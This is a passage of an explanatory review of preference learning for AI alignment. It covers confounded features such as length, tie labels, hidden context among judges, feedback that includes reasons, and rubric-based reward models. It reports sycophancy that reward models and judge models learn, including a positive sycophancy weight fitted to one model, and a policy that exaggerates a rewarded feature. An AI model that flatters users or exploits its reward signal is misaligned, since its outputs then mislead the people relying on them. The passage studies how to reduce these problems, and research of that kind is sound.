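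In the worked example, judges who give quality a weight of 0.81 and length a weight of 0.31 will call two answers equal when one is a full unit longer but 0.38 units lower in quality. A model with the same weights gives those answers equal scores, so training on the tie changes nothing. The length weight falls from 0.31 to 0.07 only if someone who does not share the judges' preference for length picks the ties.

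A developer can get ties by letting annotators mark two responses as about equal, and the discussion suggests that some companies already collect such labels and then discard those pairs. A language model could also create ties by rewriting a response in many ways without changing its quality, and a person or another model could check the result. But such rewrites can change the content without anyone noticing, as they did in the tests of tone and sentiment. Moya and colleagues say that constructing ties automatically remains an open problem.

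The reader also wanted a realistic test before drawing conclusions, and the developers agreed. In the hotel tasks, the researchers wrote the rule for quality themselves, so they could make ties by editing fields that the rule ignores. The emoji task uses real responses but an artificial cue. Neither paper tests whether ties reduce a preference for length or flattery that a model has learned from ordinary human labels. Moya and colleagues call tests on natural preference data an important next step.

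## Can the labels alone show which difference the judge cared about?

To choose ties, someone must decide which differences matter, and ordinary labels often can't show which ones do. Labels can separate the effects of two features if the features vary independently and the judges apply the same standard. Preference data often meet neither condition, so some researchers also ask judges for their reasons or score responses against written criteria.

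### What comparisons leave undetermined

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) describes formally how many reward functions can fit the same comparisons equally well, even with unlimited data. Some of this ambiguity is harmless. For example, adding a constant to all of a prompt's scores doesn't change how its responses rank. Features that always change together are a bigger problem because, as with the prime-number pair, more labels of the same kind can't show how much weight the judges gave each feature.

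Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, treat this as a problem of causal inference. A prompt with two responses is like a treatment in a medical trial, and the label is the outcome. The developer wants to know what a judge would have chosen if one response had been more concise, say, but sees only the choice the judge actually made. Labels can answer such questions under four conditions:

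- The recorded label is the choice the judge would make when shown that pair.
- Nothing about the judges influences both which pairs they see and which responses they prefer.
- A limited set of features captures everything in the text that affects the choice.
- Every combination of those features has some chance of appearing.

These conditions are sufficient but not necessary. The last one fails when two features always coincide and nearly fails when some combinations are rare. For example, complete answers are seldom brief, so few pairs show how judges weigh completeness against brevity.

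To measure how much rare combinations reduce a reward model's accuracy, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar built training sets from UltraFeedback in which truthfulness and instruction-following were correlated to different degrees. They generated the labels from a known reward that gave truthfulness a weight of one quarter and instruction-following three quarters. The table shows the reward models' accuracy on new pairs.

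| Correlation in training | Test pairs with the same correlation | Test pairs with a negative correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 69.3% | 64.5% |
| 0.3 | 68.3% | 62.0% |
| 0.6 | 67.8% | 59.7% |
| 0.9 | 67.6% | 57.8% |

The correlation in UltraFeedback as a whole is 0.63. Training on uncorrelated data still left a gap of 4.8 points between the two tests, so the correlation explains only about half of the 9.8-point gap in the last row. A designer would want to reward both features, so confounding can distort the balance between two good qualities as well as reward a bad one.

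Kobalczyk and van der Schaar recommend deliberately creating the missing combinations instead of collecting more ordinary data. The combinations have to appear within each kind of task, because the best level of conciseness may differ between a summary and a story.

### Judges whose aims the model cannot see

The condition about judges fails easily when the same people write the prompts and judge the responses. Medical experts, for example, may ask about niche topics and prefer answers full of jargon. A reward model trained on their choices could favour jargon even when a layperson asks about the same topics.

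HH-RLHF has a similar structure, because its judges assessed helpfulness on one set of prompts and harmlessness on another. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar used a version with added synthetic labels to test each aim on the other set of prompts. They gave the reward models the aim for each pair, but models trained only on the original combinations of aim and prompt set were less than 55% accurate on the new ones. Including some of the new combinations in training helped, as did a design that discouraged the model from using prompt type as a clue to the aim.

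The reward model's input usually doesn't include what the judge was aiming for. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call anything that influences the labels but is missing from the model's input *hidden context*. They imagine a college-admissions chatbot whose users mostly come from high-income families. Most users would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students, so the chatbot is trained to mention it less. Students who need the grant lose much more from this than the majority gains.

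They prove that standard preference learning ranks responses by their *Borda count*, a quantity from voting theory, if all pairs are equally likely to be compared and the model is flexible enough. For a response $a$ in a set of responses $A$, it is

$$\text{BC}(a) = \frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{b \in A} P(a \succ b),$$

the average chance that a judge drawn at random prefers $a$ to another response. It counts how often people prefer a response but gives too little weight to how much they care. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) has an example in which 90% of people value one response at 0.5 and another at 1, while the remaining 10% value them at 0.5 and −10. The second response has the lower average value, −0.1 against 0.5. Under the Bradley–Terry model it still wins 56% of comparisons, so DPO favours it.

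Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the ranking by average value from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) proves a related limit for anonymous choices, which show the overall direction of preference but not what the disagreement means. For example, a 60–40 split could come from judges who all find the decision close, or from two groups with firm, opposing views.

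A model can at least detect that the labels leave something out. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models to predict a range of possible scores for each response instead of a single score. In one version, the text explained 89% of the variation in scores for the helpfulness data and 77% for the harmlessness data, but only 53% when they combined the two. The drop is a sign that the standards conflict, but it doesn't show how. On prompts designed to trick a model into giving harmful answers, an ordinary reward model trained on the combined data preferred the harmful answer 25.1% of the time. Scoring each response by the low end of its predicted range cut this to 13.4% in the better version. With this scoring, accuracy on helpfulness was 66.2%, compared with 68.2% for the ordinary model.

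Knowing which judge gave which rating can help further. *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* (Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues, 2025) proves that the features all judges rely on can be recovered if the judges' other tastes differ enough and each judge's reward is a weighted sum of features. These shared features are the core ones only if every judge uses all the core features and no spurious feature appeals to every judge. If all the judges like long answers, the method treats length as a core feature. The paper's experiments cover a different case, in which the developer already knows the spurious feature.

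### Who decides what is spurious?

If everyone likes long answers, it is debatable whether length is spurious. Bell and Wang found four standards for spuriousness in machine-learning papers. One is that a model should use only the correlations a person would use, which makes a feature the judges rely on legitimate. This standard was the least common, at 18% of their sample, compared with 28% for harmfulness and 36% for relevance to the task. The most common was whether the correlation holds on new data.

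The case for deferring to the judges is that developers collect preferences because they can't write down what makes a response good. Lists can make an answer easier to use, warmth can matter to someone in distress, and some people ask because they want detail. A designer who removes the reward for these features replaces many people's choices with one team's taste, while calling the change a technical correction. The effect may be large, since Chen and colleagues found that in PRISM, length, formatting and refusal language were at least as strongly associated with ratings as text-based estimates of the qualities participants had been asked about.

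A choice can reflect haste or flattery rather than a considered preference, and the judges may not resemble the eventual users. A reward model that favors length doesn't prove that the judges wanted length. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, trained reward models on HH-RLHF after randomly swapping the chosen and rejected responses in half the pairs, which removes any consistent information about preference. The models' scores still correlated with length at 0.39, compared with 0.16 with the original labels. A policy can also exaggerate a mild preference far beyond what any judge intended, as the model that turned nearly every word into a heading did.

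Part of this dispute is factual, and controlled edits can settle it. When researchers varied one feature at a time, people still favoured structured answers but mostly rejected jargon. Removing a reward for jargon therefore overrides far fewer people's preferences than removing a reward for structure. The remaining question is when a designer may override a real preference. The case for doing so is strongest when the preference works against the judge's own interests, as with flattery that hides a mistake, or when it harms a minority, as in the Pell Grant example. It is much weaker for harmless matters of taste, where a model could adapt to the user instead.

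### Asking judges for reasons

Judges could also say which difference mattered. In *Pragmatic Feature Preferences*, Peng, Sun and colleagues (2024) ask people to compare individual features as well as whole examples, and to describe which features were important. The method treats any feature a person doesn't mention as irrelevant to that choice, and creates new pairs by swapping that feature's values between the two options while keeping the label.

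Suppose a judge picks a correct answer that is 40 words longer than a wrong one, and mentions only correctness. The method adds a pair in which the correct answer is 40 words shorter. If the lead is 2 in both pairs, the weights must satisfy

$$w_{\text{correct}} + 4w_{\text{length}} = 2, \qquad w_{\text{correct}} - 4w_{\text{length}} = 2,$$

so the weight on length is 0 and the weight on correctness is 2. One sentence from the judge has supplied the independent variation that was missing from the original pair.

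Peng and colleagues tested this on a task where people choose between mushrooms described by six features, such as colour and smell. Reward models learned from fewer examples than with ordinary comparisons, especially when only one feature mattered. The result held in a study with 36 people, but the researchers gave them the rule for scoring mushrooms. The study therefore shows that people can communicate a rule they know, but it didn't test whether they can identify the reasons for their own choices. Swapping a feature is also much easier in a table of mushrooms than in text, where changing the length or tone of an answer can change its content.

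Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, use reasons without editing anything. Their simulated robot had to handle the larger of two cubes, and in each training task the larger cube was always the same colour. A language model turns the reason "the cube is larger" into a direction $\psi$ in the space where the reward model represents behaviour. The method splits each representation $\phi$ into a part along that direction and a remainder:

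$$\phi_{\parallel} = \frac{\phi \cdot \psi}{|\psi|^2}\,\psi, \qquad \phi_{\perp} = \phi - \phi_{\parallel}.$$

Training makes the first part predict the choice. The stricter version also pushes the remainder to give both options equal reward. When the colours were swapped in the cube-pickup task, accuracy was 82%, compared with 60% for a model trained on the same two tasks without reasons. Accuracy was still 78% when only a quarter of the pairs came with a reason.

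The reason probably didn't do this alone. If size and colour always coincide, the loss allows the model to represent colour along the direction labelled "larger". But the larger cube was red in one training task and blue in the other, and the shared reason encouraged the model to find what the tasks had in common. A program also supplied the reasons, so they were always true.

### Scoring by written criteria

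A *rubric-based reward model* scores a response on written criteria and takes a weighted sum of the scores. In *From Constitutions to Control*, Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026) built one from Anthropic's published constitution for Claude, which describes how the company wants the model to behave. A Claude model turned the constitution into 329 criteria, and the researchers used 89 of them.

Three language models, Gemma 3 12B, Qwen3 14B and GPT-OSS 20B, supplied the preferences. Each model scored responses on the criteria, then ranked the responses with the full constitution in the prompt. Gaebler and colleagues fitted a separate set of weights to each model's rankings, using an extension of the Bradley–Terry model that handles more than two responses.

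Sycophancy was measured by asking the model again with the user's opinion removed, then checking whether its judgement changed. This avoids penalising deserved praise. The fitted weight on sycophancy was positive for Gemma, although the constitution discourages it. The weight was near zero for Qwen and negative for GPT-OSS.

A positive weight on sycophancy doesn't prove that Gemma ranked responses higher because they were flattering. Sycophancy might be a proxy for a quality that the other 88 criteria omit or measure badly. Gemma also did both the scoring and the ranking, so its errors in the two could be related. But a developer can see and change the weight without knowing where it came from.

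Gaebler and colleagues added penalties for sycophancy and for disagreeing merely to seem independent. They then trained each model to imitate the highest-scoring responses. They tested the models by asking them to rate the same text twice, once after a user said they liked it and once after a user said they disliked it. The gap between the two ratings shrank substantially for all three models, even for a type of text absent from training, though some of it remained.

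They also refitted the weights with a constraint that undesirable behaviours could not have positive weights and desirable ones could not have negative weights. This rules out Gemma's reward for sycophancy but doesn't necessarily penalise it, because the weight can be zero. The experiments gave qualitatively similar results with the constrained weights, and the constrained reward agreed with conventional reward models nearly as well as the unconstrained one did.

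Restricting a reward model to written criteria can also keep it from learning a bias. Gaebler and colleagues altered preference labels to favour job recommendations that matched gender stereotypes. Conventional reward models passed the bias on to the policy, but rubric-based ones passed on little of it, with or without the sign constraint. One criterion measured whether the model treated men and women differently, but none recorded which jobs it recommended to each. The restriction also prevents the reward model from learning good qualities that the rubric omits.

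Writing criteria down doesn't separate features that always occur together, so the researchers also had to create varied responses, for example by asking for five reviews of the same poem that justified ratings from 1 to 5. They selected from fixed sets of responses, so the experiments don't show whether a policy trained with reinforcement learning would learn to exploit the rubric.

### Do stated reasons match what moved the judge?

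These methods work less well if people don't know why they chose a response. PRISM participants said which qualities mattered to them before they rated any responses. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024) reports that these answers were not highly correlated with the qualities participants later said had influenced their choices. Chen and colleagues found that the reasons people gave reflected how they perceived a response more than its measurable features. For example, someone may sincerely call an answer "helpful" partly because it is long.

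Wu tested reasons more directly by asking fifty people to choose between pairs of AI responses and then explain their choices. Four times per person, the explanation page showed the response they had rejected in place of the one they had chosen. Participants failed to notice 91% of these swaps. One had chosen an accurate account of why Lucifer is called the morning star, then praised the rejected answer, which calls Lucifer a planet, as "specific and accurate". The experiment shows that people can invent reasons after choosing. It doesn't show that their choices had no basis, since some explanations matched the original choice even though the participant hadn't reported the swap.

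Language models that explain their judgements have a similar problem. *R-Align* (2026) examined two of them on three benchmarks, using Gemini 3 Pro to check the explanations. The rate of correct choices with unsound explanations ranged from 37% to 62% for one model and from 20% to 40% for the other.

A person's past choices can be enough to predict similar decisions, but predicting a decision doesn't require knowing the reason for it. In *Should I State or Should I Show?* (2026), an AI agent predicted people's decisions about risk more accurately from their earlier choices than from their own statements of their preferences, and as few as two choices could be as informative as a statement.

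A developer can test a judge's stated reason by editing the responses. If the judge says the longer answer won because it was correct, the developer can cut it to the length of the other answer while keeping everything the judge considers important. If the judge then prefers the other answer, length probably mattered too.
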